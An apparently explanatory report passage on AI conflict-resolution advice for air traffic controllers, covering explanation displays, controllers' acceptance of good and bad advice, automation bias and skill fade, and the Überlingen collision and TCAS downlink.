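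Most controllers felt that they didn't need the software's help with two aircraft, but could use it with three or more. However, heat maps and storyboards take longest to read when there are three or more aircraft. Hurter and colleagues recommend keeping such explanations out of urgent decisions and using them for training and for reviewing events afterwards.

### Ranked clearances in TAPAS

Valle and colleagues describe very different displays for the two tools in TAPAS, the project with Spanish controllers. The tool for traffic managers gave detailed explanations. It modelled each flight as a separate agent that used a neural network to decide every ten minutes how much extra delay to take on the ground. A second program learned to imitate the network's choices with a decision tree, which the display used to give arguments for a choice and counterarguments for alternatives.

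Traffic managers thought the explanations were suitable but sometimes unclear, and that the tool offered too much detail for daily work. They wanted to see the effect on each sector, with totals such as minutes of delay saved. They were also willing to trust an effective tool without many explanations. They already rely on Eurocontrol's CASA, a program that allocates delays without explaining them, because it solves the problem. The CASA example is less helpful for separation tools, because controllers can't safely learn from a tool's mistakes in live traffic.

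The conflict-resolution tool had no explanation component. One table showed the aircraft in conflict, the time remaining, the predicted distance and a red bar for severity. Another ranked possible clearances by how likely they were to solve the conflict. Controllers understood the conflicts and proposals quickly, even when they disagreed with the ranking. They found the separate map of the conflict unnecessary because the radar already showed the same thing. They were happier once the tool moved from a second screen onto the radar display.

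They also preferred to see only the top-ranked solution by default, with the others available on request. This saves reading time, but the controller will often see the alternatives only after deciding that something is wrong with the first choice. The list could also include a poor option that ranked second because the software hadn't considered a basic fact, such as how high the aircraft can fly.

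Valle and colleagues conclude that seeing a solution's effect before deciding is more valuable than an explanation. For A and B, the controller would see a line showing B passing 7.2 miles behind A and the point where B rejoins its route.

### Why not climb instead?

A controller who planned to climb B may not need a full account of the left turn. The useful answer is "because C is at 31,000 feet". This is a contrastive explanation, which gives the reason the software advised one action rather than another. A related form describes how different circumstances would have changed the advice, such as "had A been farther away, the software would not have advised a turn".

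The second sentence is wrong for many distances. If A were 3 miles farther from the crossing, the aircraft would be on a collision course. A would have to be just over 10 miles farther away before B could safely fly straight on. The conflict would also disappear if A were just over 4 miles closer, because A would then pass well in front of B. A precise version, "no turn needed if A were 10.1 miles farther back", is correct, but a controller can't move A back 10 miles, so it's more useful to a developer or a trainee.

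Text can convey either form, and it can be very short. In interviews for *Do ATCOs Need Explanations, and Why?* (Fennedy, Hilburn and colleagues, 2025), one controller suggested a "Why?" button that would show a sentence or highlight the relevant traffic, and another said a few keywords would be enough. A button keeps the screen clear, but like the hidden part of a ranked list, it helps only a controller who already has a question.

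### When controllers ask for reasons

Fennedy and colleagues interviewed eight licensed controllers from four countries for at least two hours each. The controllers imagined a busy sector where software proposed turning one aircraft and changing another's level. For each of 11 goals, such as ensuring safety, learning from the software or writing a report, the researchers asked whether the controller would accept the advice and whether they would need an explanation.

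All eight needed an explanation for writing reports, and seven needed one to justify a decision to a supervisor. Six wanted one to learn from the software or to understand why it had treated two similar conflicts differently. When the advice matched their own plan, all eight would accept it. Seven needed no explanation in that case, and the eighth wanted one available on request.

Half of the controllers wanted an explanation when they disagreed with the advice. The others were undecided or saw little point in one, since they had already decided to do something else. Five thought explanations unnecessary when they doubted the system, and one of them said that a controller who distrusts the software will be sceptical of its explanation too.

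The controllers also ranked the goals by importance, with safety first and reports and communication last. The order makes sense, although the differences weren't statistically significant with only eight people. Controllers were therefore most united in wanting explanations for the tasks they considered least important to controlling traffic. They were also answering questions about an imagined system, with no aircraft waiting.

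Controllers save time by not asking for an explanation when the advice matches their own plan, but they and the software can make the same mistake. If the controller has overlooked aircraft C and C is also missing from the software's data, the controller will plan to climb aircraft B and the software will advise the same. The controller will be more confident because the advice agrees with the plan, and will not press the "Why?" button.

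An always-on display would do better here. In their Project Bluebird paper, Procter and colleagues tested two techniques that don't require the controller to ask a question. One marks the aircraft that limit what the software can do with a flight, and the other draws the flight's planned path. If aircraft C is on the radar but unmarked when the software advises the climb, an attentive controller could notice the omission.

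In the Bluebird sessions, controllers watched Hawk and Falcon work simulated traffic and said aloud what they thought of it. The marks helped them work out what the agents had considered, and the marks and plans together helped them interpret the clearances. But understanding an agent didn't always make them trust it. When one agent repeatedly failed to plan early for a pair of aircraft, a controller described building up an "increasing amount of negativity towards it". Procter and colleagues conclude that controllers may distrust even a safe, transparent agent if its work falls below their professional standards. They call their findings preliminary and don't report how many controllers took part.

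That seems a reasonable way for trust to develop. If the display clearly shows that the software controls badly, the controller should trust it less. A developer who measures an explanation by how much trust it creates would count the lower trust as a failure.

### The real reason or a likely story

An explanation can report the calculation that produced the advice, or it can be a plausible account made afterwards. If the screen presents a separate check, such as "B will pass 7.2 miles behind A", as the software's reason, the controller may rely on it and mispredict what the software will do next.

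People can also infer a false reason for an action. The Bluebird display listed recent clearances, from which controllers could judge whether Hawk behaved as if it had a plan. Hawk never plans beyond its next clearance, so a controller could see a sensible plan that didn't exist.

The problem is harder with neural networks. Mehmeti, Gigante and Venticinque (2025), in *Explainable Reinforcement Learning for Assisting Air Traffic Controllers*, took their explanation directly from the network. They trained an agent to steer one aircraft around a circular no-fly zone, by turning 5 degrees left, turning 5 degrees right or flying straight on. For each choice, the network estimates a value, Q, the total reward it expects, and takes the action with the highest one. The explanation is a bar chart, called a saliency map, of how strongly that highest value responds to small changes in each input:

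saliency = ∂Q_max / ∂s

Here s is the list of inputs, such as the aircraft's position and heading. The bars for the no-fly zone grew as the aircraft approached it, which seems a sensible change of priorities. But a change in an input might raise the values of all three actions equally, producing a long bar without affecting the choice. The zone also stayed in the middle of the map throughout the experiment, so the network never had to learn what happens when the zone moves. The bars are real measurements of the network, but they don't explain why it chose left rather than right. The researchers plan to add counterfactual explanations, such as "had A been farther away", and haven't tested the bars with controllers.

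The TAPAS traffic tool explains its neural network's decisions with a decision tree that imitates the network. *XDQN* (2023) applied a similar method to the same kind of traffic problem, but its imitating model was too complicated to read directly, so it needed a further calculation to show how much each input contributed. The user then gets an explanation of the imitating model rather than of the program that made the decision.

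A developer can start by measuring how often the imitation makes the same choice as the original on new cases, which *Interpreting Blackbox Models via Model Extraction* (2017) calls fidelity. A high score can still hide important errors. Suppose the network advises a turn in five of 100 cases and does nothing in the rest. An imitation that agrees with it in 98 cases could still be wrong about two of the five turns, and controllers need the turns explained.

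*CDT* (2020) warns that fidelity isn't sufficient and also compares imitations from repeated training runs. If one tree explains B's turn by A's speed and another, equally accurate, explains it by A's distance, the developer has no good reason to show either to a controller.

The most direct way to test an explanation is to change the traffic and run the original software again. If, according to the explanation, no turn would be needed with A 10.1 miles farther back, the developer can put A there and check whether the software still advises one. Bluebird's learning agent might still turn B, because its reward penalises small predicted distances even when they are above the minimum. The explanation would then match the separation rule but not the agent's behaviour.

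The developer can test "B can't climb because of C" the same way, by removing C and checking whether the software now advises the climb. If it doesn't, C may not have affected the choice, or there may be a second reason, such as an agreement with the next sector. The developer would have to remove both C and the second reason to find out.

Passing these tests matters a great deal for reports, the one use that all eight of Fennedy and colleagues' controllers agreed on. Two of them also liked that AI could write the report "in a way that protects me". Software that can write a report that protects a controller can also write one that protects its own manufacturer, and either could read better than the record of what the software actually calculated.

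## How controllers respond to correct and incorrect advice

A truthful explanation is useful if it helps controllers accept good advice and reject bad advice. Researchers know a fair amount about when controllers accept good advice but much less about how they respond to bad advice, because two of the best-documented experiments with working controllers included none.

### Four outcomes

An advisory can be correct or bad, and the controller can accept or reject it:

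| | Controller accepts | Controller rejects |
|---|---|---|
| Correct advice | The aircraft stay apart | The controller has to find another solution, which may be better or worse |
| Bad advice | The aircraft may lose separation | The controller has caught the error |

Advice is "correct" here if following it would ensure separation in the real traffic, including any aircraft missing from the software's data. "Climb B to 31,000 feet" is incorrect if C is in the way, even if the software's data shows no conflict. Advice that keeps all aircraft separated is correct even if it involves a clumsy detour.

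Suppose a manufacturer reports that controllers accept 95 percent of its system's advice. Here are two controllers who fit that description, each with 1,000 advisories, of which 10 were bad:

| | First controller | Second controller |
|---|---|---|
| Correct advice accepted | 940 | 950 |
| Correct advice rejected | 50 | 40 |
| Bad advice rejected | 0 | 10 |
| Bad advice accepted | 10 | 0 |
| Acceptance rate | 95 percent | 95 percent |

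The first controller passed on every bad clearance and the second passed on none. If q is the share of advice that is bad, a is the share of correct advice the controller accepts, and b is the share of bad advice the controller accepts, then:

acceptance rate = (1 − q)a + qb

When q, the share of advisories that are incorrect, is 1 percent, changing b, the probability that a controller accepts an incorrect advisory, from 0 to 1 raises the overall acceptance rate by only one percentage point. The only way to measure b is to give controllers incorrect advice and count how often they accept it. This would take a long time in live traffic, because showing that b is below 5 percent requires roughly 60 incorrect advisories, which would occur among about 6,000 advisories in total. A simulation can include more errors, but controllers then start looking for them.

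### Sixteen controllers and their own solutions

The European project MUFASA tested whether controllers would accept advice from software that solved conflicts exactly as they did. Nobody could build such software, so the researchers faked it. *Strategic Conformance* (Westin, 2017), a doctoral thesis at Delft, reports the results.

Sixteen controllers from Shannon in Ireland first resolved conflicts by hand in two-minute simulations. Three were trainees near the end of their training and one worked in a tower. The researchers spent two weeks turning the recorded solutions into advisories. The controllers then came back to the same traffic, with the map rotated and the route points renamed so that they wouldn't recognise it. This time they received advice from what they believed was automation. Half of the advisories were their own earlier solutions, and the rest were a colleague's solutions,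 which were different but also worked.

All the aircraft flew at one level, with no wind, at four times normal speed. The controllers had 15 seconds to respond.

| Source of the advice | Accepted | Rejected | Average response time |
|---|---|---|---|
| The controller's own solution | 192 of 256 (75.0 percent) | 64 | 4.9 seconds |
| A colleague's solution | 145 of 256 (56.6 percent) | 111 | 5.9 seconds |

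(Sixteen controllers with 16 advised runs each, as the method describes, would have received 256 advisories in total and not 512. The number of separate decisions may therefore be smaller than the table suggests.)

Strategic conformance, the match between the system's way of solving a conflict and the controller's own, raised acceptance of the system's advice by about a third. But when the system suggested the controllers' own solutions, they still rejected them a quarter of the time, and in debriefings they said they hadn't recognised the solutions as their own.

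One possible reason is that they disliked taking advice from a machine. Westin tested this with five experienced controllers, who were told that some advice came from software and some from another controller. In questionnaires they preferred the human adviser. In the simulation the source made no clear difference, though five people are too few to rule out a moderate bias.

Inconsistency among the controllers' own solutions looks like a better explanation. Westin reviewed the conflicts they had solved by hand and found that they mostly kept to a broad approach, such as sending one aircraft behind the other, but were much less consistent about which way to turn and by how much. A controller might always send B behind A, but with a 10-degree turn one day and a 20-degree turn the next. Practice could also have contributed, since all the controllers had already worked the same traffic by hand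 and might have found a better solution.

Traffic level affected acceptance nearly as much as the source of the advice did. Controllers accepted 74.6 percent of advisories in busy scenarios and 57.0 percent in quiet ones. They also rated their agreement with each advisory. The gap in ratings between their own solutions and a colleague's was about half as large in busy traffic, although that result was not statistically significant (p = 0.095). Westin suspects that people under time pressure didn't finish evaluating the advice. If so, controllers would also be more likely to accept bad advice in busy traffic.

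MUFASA can't show whether controllers would reject incorrect advice. Its controllers were told that the advice would always solve the conflict, though perhaps not in the best way, so they had no need to check whether it was safe. All 175 rejections were of correct advice.

MUFASA also compared requiring the controller's approval with giving the controller a veto. If an advisory went unanswered for 15 seconds, it lapsed in some runs and took effect in others. Westin found no difference between the two arrangements and merged the results. But they differ only when the time runs out, which controllers seldom allowed, so the experiment doesn't show how a veto works when a controller is too busy to answer.

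### Personal, group and optimised advice

The next project, MAHALO, used machine learning instead of replays and varied how much information the display showed. Westin, Borst and colleagues report the results in *Personalized and transparent AI support for ATC conflict detection and resolution*.

Reports of the project give different numbers of participating controllers. *Transparent and Personalised AI Support in Air Traffic Control* gives 36, with 20 in the first simulation and 16 in the second. Westin and colleagues give 34 but excluded two because of faulty data, leaving 18 in Italy and 14 in Sweden. The 1,296 recorded solutions fit the larger number, because 36 people solving 36 conflicts each would produce exactly that many. Two controllers probably took part only in the first stage.

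In that first stage, each controller solved six conflicts six times by hand. Four to six weeks later the same people supervised an agent that handled the routine work and proposed a turn for each conflict. The turn came from one of three sources:

- **Personal:** a model of how that controller had solved the conflict before.
- **Group:** a neural network trained on all the controllers' solutions together.
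- **Optimised:** a learning program that ignored the controllers' habits and tried to avoid losses of separation with as little detour as possible.

Controllers also used three displays. The first showed only a line for the advised heading, the second added the solution-space diagram, and the third added a sentence that included the software's target separation. Every controller saw all nine combinations in each of two conflicts, for 18 runs. They could accept the turn, adjust it by a few degrees, reverse its direction or change it to a climb or descent. Only the Swedish group could reject it outright and move the other aircraft.

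The results depended heavily on the country and the conflict:

| Simulation and crossing angle | What controllers did | Agreement ratings |
|---|---|---|
| Italy, 68 degrees | Usually took optimised advice as given and nudged the rest | Highest for optimised advice |
| Italy, 134 degrees | No significant difference | Depended on the display |
| Sweden, 68 degrees | Usually took personal advice as given, and often changed the rest | Personal and optimised above group |
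| Sweden, 134 degrees | Usually took personal and group advice as given, and often changed optimised advice | Personal and group above optimised |

Workload differed in only one of the four cases, the 134-degree conflict in Italy. It rose as the advice became less personal, but no two kinds of advice differed significantly in workload. Response time also differed in one case, the 68-degree conflict in Sweden, where controllers answered personal advice faster than group advice.

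The display had no significant main effect on any measure. If anything, controllers tended to accept advice less often when they saw more information. Westin and colleagues sensibly suggest that a controller who can see the target separation can also see that it isn't the one they would have chosen. At 134 degrees in Italy, more information raised agreement with group advice but lowered agreement with personal and optimised advice.

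Italian controllers liked the optimised advice much more than Swedish controllers did, but the two groups received different advice. In Italy the program aimed for 6.6 or 7.7 miles of separation and gave its advice 20 seconds into the run. In Sweden it aimed for more than 10 miles and gave its advice after at least 96 seconds, by which time many controllers may have had their own plan.

The personal advice also did not closely match how each controller solved conflicts. Six solutions to each conflict were too few to train a stable model, so the researchers built the personal models from whatever patterns they could find. Most controllers varied in which aircraft they moved, which way they turned it and how much room they left. At 68 degrees in Italy, controllers rated the optimised advice as more like their own solution than the personal advice was.

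The most useful lead is separation distance. Westin and colleagues split the controllers by how close their usual separation was to the optimised program's target. With the fullest display at 134 degrees in Italy, the half closer to the target typically kept the advised separation, while the other half changed it by about 2.6 miles. This result needs some caution because seven measures, three displays and four cases make up to 84 comparisons, of which about four would be significant by chance. Eleven were significant, including one in the opposite direction.

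The MAHALO researchers' *Guidelines for Artificial Intelligence in Air Traffic Management* (Cocchioni, Bonelli and colleagues, 2023), which combines MAHALO with the ARTIMATION display tests, reports that controllers rejected some valid solutions only because they would have done it differently. This fits the evidence well. A companion paper by Cocchioni and colleagues goes further and claims that "as long as the system is doing the right thing, transparency is not required".

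To check whether the system is doing the right thing, a controller needs a display that shows the target separation. A test with only workable advice can't measure how much the display helps with this, and neither account of the experiment describes any deliberately unsafe advice. CORDIS's *Finding automation's place within air traffic control systems* reports that the controllers were open to using the system but less keen on accepting every proposal without inspecting it first.

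### Advice that copies the controller

Controllers in MUFASA responded to personalised advice a second faster. Such advice also saves them from spending time questioning a solution just because it is unfamiliar. When two solutions are equally safe, the software might as well propose the one the controller prefers.

A familiar style can also make bad advice more acceptable. Westin warns that personalised systems can influence trust and acceptance regardless of how well they perform. In MUFASA, matching the controller's style raised acceptance of correct advice by 18 percentage points. MUFASA did not measure the effect on bad advice, but if the increase were the same, a hypothetical controller who had accepted 20 percent of bad advice would then accept 38 percent, letting through nearly twice as many errors.

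Software that copies a controller's decisions is also poor at catching that controller's mistakes. Suppose a controller overlooks traffic at the new level in one climb out of 50, and software working separately does so in one out of 100. If the mistakes are independent, both will overlook the traffic in about one climb out of 5,000. Software that had learned the controller's habit perfectly would overlook it every time the controller did, or in one climb out of 50.

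A developer can avoid the worst of this by checking every solution for separation first and personalising only among those that pass. The software could still copy a controller's preference for narrow margins. A headwind 40 knots stronger than forecast took about two miles off the distance between A and B. If the system were fitted to a controller who likes to leave 6.5 miles, the same headwind would bring them to about 4.5 miles apart, and the controller would probably have agreed with the advice.

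Cocchioni and colleagues recognise the risk of software copying the controller. They recommend that the software look for the best solution, adjust that solution to the controller where appropriate, and give its reasons when it goes against the controller's preference. They also recommend evaluating the software against performance targets, however consistent the controller is. This is a better plan than imitation, but any personal target separation would still need a minimum that allows for wind errors and slow pilots.

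The recommendation to show the advisory before the controller has decided what to do is harder to accept. Earlier timing would certainly prevent some disagreements, but it could leave controllers without a plan of their own to compare with the software's, and that comparison is an easy way to spot a mistake.

### When the aid is wrong

In *Automation in Future Air Traffic Management*, Metzger and Parasuraman (2005) tested experienced, fully qualified controllers with an aid that detected conflicts between aircraft but made some errors. The simulated traffic followed the idea of free flight, in which pilots choose their own headings, levels and speeds and are mainly responsible for keeping separated from nearby aircraft.

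In the first experiment the aid was reliable, and the controllers performed better and reported less mental workload with it. In the second it was inaccurate, and they detected one particular conflict better without it.

It would be easy to read too much into the second result. An aid can make people worse at the conflicts it gets wrong and still leave them better off overall. Suppose a controller working alone misses 2 percent of conflicts. With the aid, the same controller misses 0.5 percent when it is right and 30 percent when it is wrong. If it is wrong about one conflict in 100, the total is:

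0.99 × 0.5 + 0.01 × 30 = 0.8 percent

That is less than half the rate without the aid. If the aid is wrong about one conflict in 20, the total rises to 2 percent, the same as without it. These rates are invented, and the break-even point depends on them. A buyer therefore needs to know both how often the aid is wrong and how people behave when it is.

The experiment also covered conflict detection. If the aid fails to flag a conflict, the controller might still notice it on radar. Bad advice about a conflict the controller has already seen is a somewhat different problem, because the controller has to find the flaw in a plausible solution.

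The closest evidence on that problem is the Delft test with the lagging position report, in which people who had never worked as controllers often accepted the wrong advice. The working controllers in TAPAS caught every malfunction, but an obvious breakdown is easier to catch than a wrong level proposed with no sign of a fault.

The amount of automation also seems to matter. General Aviation News (2009) describes a study in which Sethumadhavan trained 72 people on a simple air traffic simulator with four levels of automation. When the system failed, those who had worked with more automation were worse at detecting collisions. The participants were trained for the experiment, so the result may not apply to experienced controllers.

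*Towards a Theory on Process Automation Effects* (2025) distinguishes two habits that could produce such results. Complacency is the general expectation that the automation will work, without knowing whether it will. Automation bias is relying on it without monitoring or checking what it does. A complacent controller assumes that the software has taken C into account, while a controller with automation bias accepts the climb without checking what is at 31,000 feet.

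Even diligent controllers can fall into either habit. If one advisory in 100 is bad and a proper check takes ten seconds, a controller spends about 17 minutes checking for each error found. Most of that time will feel wasted, especially when pilots are waiting on the frequency. A more reliable system makes this worse. If one advisory in 1,000 is bad, finding each error takes almost three hours of checking.

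### From controlling to monitoring

To work out a clearance, a controller has to look at the traffic, think about where each aircraft is going and choose a remedy. That work also maintains situation awareness, the controller's knowledge of what is happening in the sector and what will happen next. A controller who approves a suggested clearance can skip much of that work. Svensson and Peukert, in *User experiences and expectations towards automation and safety in air traffic control*, warn that higher levels of automation can reduce situation awareness and harm performance.

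The loss matters most when the controller has to take over. In the example with A and B, a controller who has been following the traffic may already know that C is at 31,000 feet, while one who has been approving advisories may have to find this out in the 18 seconds left to decide.

Controllers' skills fade more slowly than their awareness, and they may not notice the loss. *Towards a Theory on Process Automation Effects* describes a vicious cycle in which people lose the skills they need to take over from automation. A centre could easily speed this up, because if controllers became slower at resolving conflicts by hand, managers would have a good reason to let the software resolve more of them.

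*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) reviews evidence from several fields and links sustained use of AI to fading skills, lower vigilance and overreliance. Its most relevant warning for air traffic control is that beginners may never acquire the knowledge they would need to step in. MAHALO can't show how such beginners would cope, because its controllers averaged 21 years of experience in Italy and 16 in Sweden.

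*Trust & Air Traffic Control* (Procter and Rouncefield, 2026) reports that controllers in Britain must do at least 14 hours of controlling a month to keep their validation, which is their permission to work a particular sector. A controller who spent those hours accepting advisories might meet the requirement while hardly ever resolving a conflict alone. The paper suggests rotating roles, continuing some hands-on work and training people in the software's methods and limits. The hands-on hours would have to include difficult traffic to be of much use, but that is when a centre most wants the software's help.

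*To automate or not to automate* goes further and argues that a task should belong either to a person or to automation, because anything in between harms performance. On that view an advisory system is a mistake, since the software works out what to do and a person is responsible for the result. Maastricht's plan to fully automate the handling of basic traffic follows similar reasoning. But the evidence here doesn't support such a broad claim, because the controllers in Metzger and Parasuraman's study performed better when they shared conflict detection with a reliable aid than when they worked alone.

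### The tipping point

In *Automation acceptance in air traffic management*, Bekier found that controllers would accept increasing automation up to a "tipping point", where the system took decision-making away from them. Trust and job satisfaction, the usual explanations for acceptance, accounted for only 4 to 7 percent of the variation in controllers' willingness to accept automation.

The tipping point for acceptance was the same for people who weren't controllers, so professional pride alone doesn't explain it. People appear to accept an advisory that waits for approval, but not a clearance that goes out unless someone objects. The distinction becomes less clear when the controller has too little time to refuse.

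Interviews help explain the resistance. Bekier, Molesworth and Williamson (2011), in *Why Air Traffic Controllers Accept or Refuse Automated Technology*, asked 20 controllers at a central European centre what motivated them. They named 39 things, of which 15 were radar work, including six that involved detecting and resolving conflicts. Their most common complaint was having no traffic. An advisory system therefore takes over part of the job that controllers enjoy and leaves them with more of what bores them. Controllers would prefer it to take over the boring and standardised tasks, which is roughly what CODA's assistant does.

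All 20 also said that automation couldn't do their core tasks better than a person. Bekier and colleagues admit that the question was leading, and controllers in 2011 had no system like Falcon to compare themselves with.

*Altering user' acceptance of automation through prior automation exposure* (2016) reports that people were less willing to accept higher levels of automation after using it. Forty people learned a computer-based air traffic control program and did one exercise with automation and one without. The study covered one program and a short exposure, and a better tool might have had the opposite effect. Still, an organisation that expects resistance to fade by itself should have some evidence that it will.

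All of this concerns controllers' willingness to accept advisories, which can differ from what they do. Controllers who dislike automation may still accept most advisories when they are busy, and those who like it may reject the same advisories when traffic is light.

### Trust within a watch

Procter and Rouncefield's short paper from Project Bluebird draws on interviews and on observations of controllers at work in two British operations rooms. They are still preparing a full account. They distinguish between trust in colleagues, in the institution and in tools.

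British controllers work in watches, teams whose members share shifts and learn each other's habits. A controller working with an experienced colleague may use shortcuts and leave some coordination unspoken, which gets aircraft through the sector faster and with less fuel. The same controller is more formal with someone new or unfamiliar and states intentions explicitly. Controllers still have a minimum level of trust in a stranger because they trust the institution, which puts everyone through the same training and validation.

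A controller's trust in a colleague keeps changing. Procter and Rouncefield found that people adjust it according to what they have seen of each other and how busy everyone is. An advisory system would start like a newly validated colleague, with a certificate but no track record. It could also change more abruptly than a person. For example, a software update might alter how it handles climbs, which would make the controller's earlier experience with it misleading.

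Controllers already trust their tools conditionally in this way. They learn from experience and from colleagues which unusual cases need checking. They use what they know of how a tool works, compare it with other tools when in doubt, and follow their training never to rely on tools alone. *Trustworthy AI* (2025), another British study, concludes that an imperfect tool can be useful if controllers can recognise where it is dependable and know how to work around it where it isn't.

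This is a more realistic aim than flawless advice, but it depends on the tool failing in ways that controllers can learn. They can remember that a conflict detector is unreliable for one type of descent. The limits of a neural network are much harder to learn if its advice switches from left to right after a small change in the traffic. Comparing tools helps only if they use different data, because two programs with the same nine-hour-old wind file will give the same wrong answer.

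Personalised advice could weaken the most useful of these checks, which is controllers warning each other about a tool's mistakes. At present, they all use the same tool, so one controller's warning applies to the whole watch. If each controller has a version fitted to their own habits, a colleague's warning may not apply to it, and only the controller whose habits it learned could discover its particular faults.

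## Making advice visible to pilots, other controllers and investigators

Controllers on the same watch can warn each other about a faulty tool, but pilots, controllers in the next sector and investigators depend on the information that reaches them, which may leave out the decision they most need to know about. In 2002, missing information of this kind contributed to a collision over southern Germany that killed 71 people.

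### The Überlingen collision

On the evening of 1 July 2002, a Tupolev TU154M with 60 passengers was flying from Moscow to Barcelona, and a Boeing 757 was carrying cargo from Bergamo to Brussels. Both were at 36,000 feet under the control of a centre in Zurich, and their tracks crossed at right angles near Überlingen on Lake Constance. *Investigation Report AX001-1-2/02* (2004), from the German accident investigation bureau BFU, reconstructs what followed.

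One controller was handling all of Zurich's traffic because his colleague had gone to rest, a night-time habit that management had tolerated for years. Technicians were working on the system, so the radar was in a fallback mode that raised the separation minimum from 5 to 7 miles and removed the visual short-term conflict alert. The screen didn't show that the alert was missing, and the controller didn't know. He was also guiding a delayed Airbus towards Friedrichshafen from a second workstation, on another frequency, and trying to phone the airport on a faulty backup line.

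| Time (UTC) | Event | What reached the Zurich controller |
|---|---|---|
| 21:33:24 | The conflict alert at the neighbouring Karlsruhe centre warns of the two aircraft | Nothing, because Karlsruhe can't get through by phone |
| 21:34:49 | The controller tells the Tupolev to descend to 35,000 feet | No reply, but the Tupolev starts down |
| 21:34:56 | TCAS tells the Boeing to descend and the Tupolev to climb | Nothing |
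| 21:35:03 | The controller repeats his instruction | The Tupolev's acknowledgement |
| 21:35:19 | The Boeing's crew reports a "TCAS descent" | Nothing he notices, because the Airbus is calling on the other frequency |
| 21:35:24 | The radar display first shows the Boeing clearly descending | He is busy with the Airbus |
| 21:35:32 | The aircraft collide at 34,890 feet | |

In the Tupolev, the copilot pointed out that TCAS was commanding a climb. The pilot in command answered that the controller was guiding them down, and they kept descending. They couldn't see the Boeing's TCAS resolution advisory. They might have inferred it, because TCAS coordinates its commands so that one aircraft climbs while the other descends. But their manual was contradictory, since it prohibited manoeuvres against a TCAS resolution advisory and also described air traffic control as the basic system for avoiding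 collisions.

The controller's instruction came too late to preserve separation, but the BFU concludes that it would still have prevented the collision if TCAS had not reacted. The TCAS commands should also have prevented it if both crews had followed them. Instead, one crew followed the controller and the other followed TCAS, and both aircraft descended.

The BFU named the controller's late instruction and the Tupolev's descent against its TCAS advisory as the immediate causes. It also cited unclear international rules on TCAS and a company that let one controller work alone at night as underlying causes. It recommended that pilots follow a TCAS resolution advisory whatever the controller says, and the advisory now takes precedence.

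### Sending TCAS resolution advisories to controllers

A controller can't tell from a rule for pilots what is happening in the cockpit. Aircraft can automatically transmit their TCAS resolution advisories to the ground, and a centre could show them on the radar screen. This is called downlink. Denmark's accident investigators suggested considering it in 2001, after an incident in Copenhagen. In 2003 the pilots' federation, IFALPA, asked for something similar in *ACAS Improvements* (ACAS is the general name for systems like TCAS). BFU recommended developing downlink in 2004.

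The alternative is for the pilot to report by radio, which is unreliable. SKYbrary's *RA Downlink* (2025) cites studies from 2009 in which pilots reported only 48 percent of commands to climb or descend. Half of all reports came within 16 seconds. (The article says half of all TCAS resolution advisories, which would be hard to reconcile with the 48 percent.) The Boeing's crew took 23 seconds, because the copilot was away from his seat at first and the controller and the Tupolev's crew were using the frequency.

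Simulations gave some support for downlink. In a EUROCONTROL simulation of en-route control, controllers issued clearances that contradicted TCAS only when they had no downlink. EUROCONTROL found no sign that they fixed on the TCAS event and neglected other traffic. A similar test around airports was less useful because the runs with downlink happened to contain the more demanding kinds of TCAS event. EUROCONTROL also found it hard to stage enough of these events without making the traffic unrealistic.

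The timings make it doubtful that downlink would have saved the two aircraft at Überlingen. The controller started his first instruction seven seconds before TCAS gave its commands. His radar display was updating every 12 seconds, apparently at 21:35:00, 21:35:12 and 21:35:24. If a downlinked message had arrived with the first of these updates, he would have had three seconds to read it before repeating his instruction, and by the second he had already repeated it. But a working conflict alert would have warned him about two and a half minutes before the collision.

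Downlink also raises problems. Under the international rules, a controller goes on separating aircraft until the pilot reports a TCAS resolution advisory, so a controller who has seen the advisory on the screen but not heard it on the radio doesn't know whether to stop. Many resolution advisories don't require the pilot to leave the clearance, and showing these would clutter the screen. TCAS can also reverse a command, so the screen might still show "climb" when the cockpit display has changed to "descend". EUROCONTROL's *RA Downlink Workshop, Berlin 2009* listed responsibility, law, delay and filtering among the issues to settle.

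SESAR Joint Undertaking's *Display and use of ACAS resolution advisory downlink* (2014) reports simulations at Langen, Germany, which confirmed that showing resolution advisories to controllers was feasible but didn't settle the procedure, the safety benefit or the design. Some air navigation providers now show TCAS resolution advisories to controllers anyway. As of SKYbrary's April 2015 survey of practice, there were no international provisions for downlink, and the details varied from place to place. Britain's regulator had asked the national provider not to use the function, although the provider's systems included it.

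An active advisory system creates another way for a controller to contradict TCAS. Suppose TCAS issues aircraft B an advisory to descend. If the software doesn't receive that advisory, it detects only that B is leaving its cleared level, and may advise the controller to climb it back. A designer could send the downlinked TCAS message to the software as well, and have it withhold all advice to change B's level until the crew reports that the conflict is over. An outdated direction in the message would then do less harm, because the software would withhold advice to climb and to descend alike. The software would have to show that it was withholding advice, or the controller might think B was clear of traffic.

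### Who needs to see what

Pilots don't normally need to know that software suggested their clearance, but they need correct traffic information when a clearance is urgent. The Zurich controller told the Tupolev's crew that the other aircraft was at their two o'clock when it was at their ten o'clock, which unsettled them. An advisory could include the other aircraft's position, calculated from the same data as the manoeuvre, for the controller to read out.

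On the ground, the planning controller needs to see the advice "climb B to 31,000 feet" while the tactical controller is still considering it. Otherwise the planner may meanwhile agree by phone that B will leave the sector at 30,000 feet. The next sector should see a change only when the tactical controller has issued the clearance or needs agreement to it, because controllers there might plan around rejected advice if it appeared on their screen.

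Supervisors can't follow every advisory and don't need to. They decide how many people work each sector and whether technicians may switch something off, so they mainly need to know which functions are working, which mode the software is in and how much traffic depends on it. At Zurich, the written directives for the technical work left out which functions the controllers would lose. The supervisor there mentioned the work in general terms and went off duty at 21:00.

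The BFU recommended that workstations show clearly when the conflict alert isn't available. They should also show when advice isn't available, because an empty list of advisories looks the same whether there are no conflicts or the program has stopped.

The relieving controller takes over whatever is unfinished. Aircraft B may be on a heading with no clearance back to its route. The previous controller may have refused one climb because of aircraft C, accepted another but not yet issued the clearance, or dismissed a warning at two in the morning about the wind data. The software could list these items for the two controllers to go through together. A notice to read alone is less dependable. Neither Zurich controller read the bulletin about that night's technical work, although their duty schedule gave them time to.

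### A record that allows reconstruction

The BFU could describe the last minute at Überlingen almost second by second because it had cockpit voice and flight data recordings, radio recordings, radar data and the memory of the Tupolev's TCAS computer. The clocks used for these records had to agree closely. An eight-second error in one of them could have made it look as though the controller had contradicted an existing TCAS command.

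An advisory system needs a comparable record of each piece of advice. The invented entry below uses A and B on their usual crossing tracks at six in the morning, with a wind forecast from nine the previous evening.

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Inputs and their times | Radar positions, 05:59:57; last clearances entered, 05:41:10 for A and 05:48:32 for B; wind forecast, 21:00 the previous day |
| Software and model | Program 4.2, settings file 17, aircraft performance model 9 |
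| Mode | Controller's approval required |
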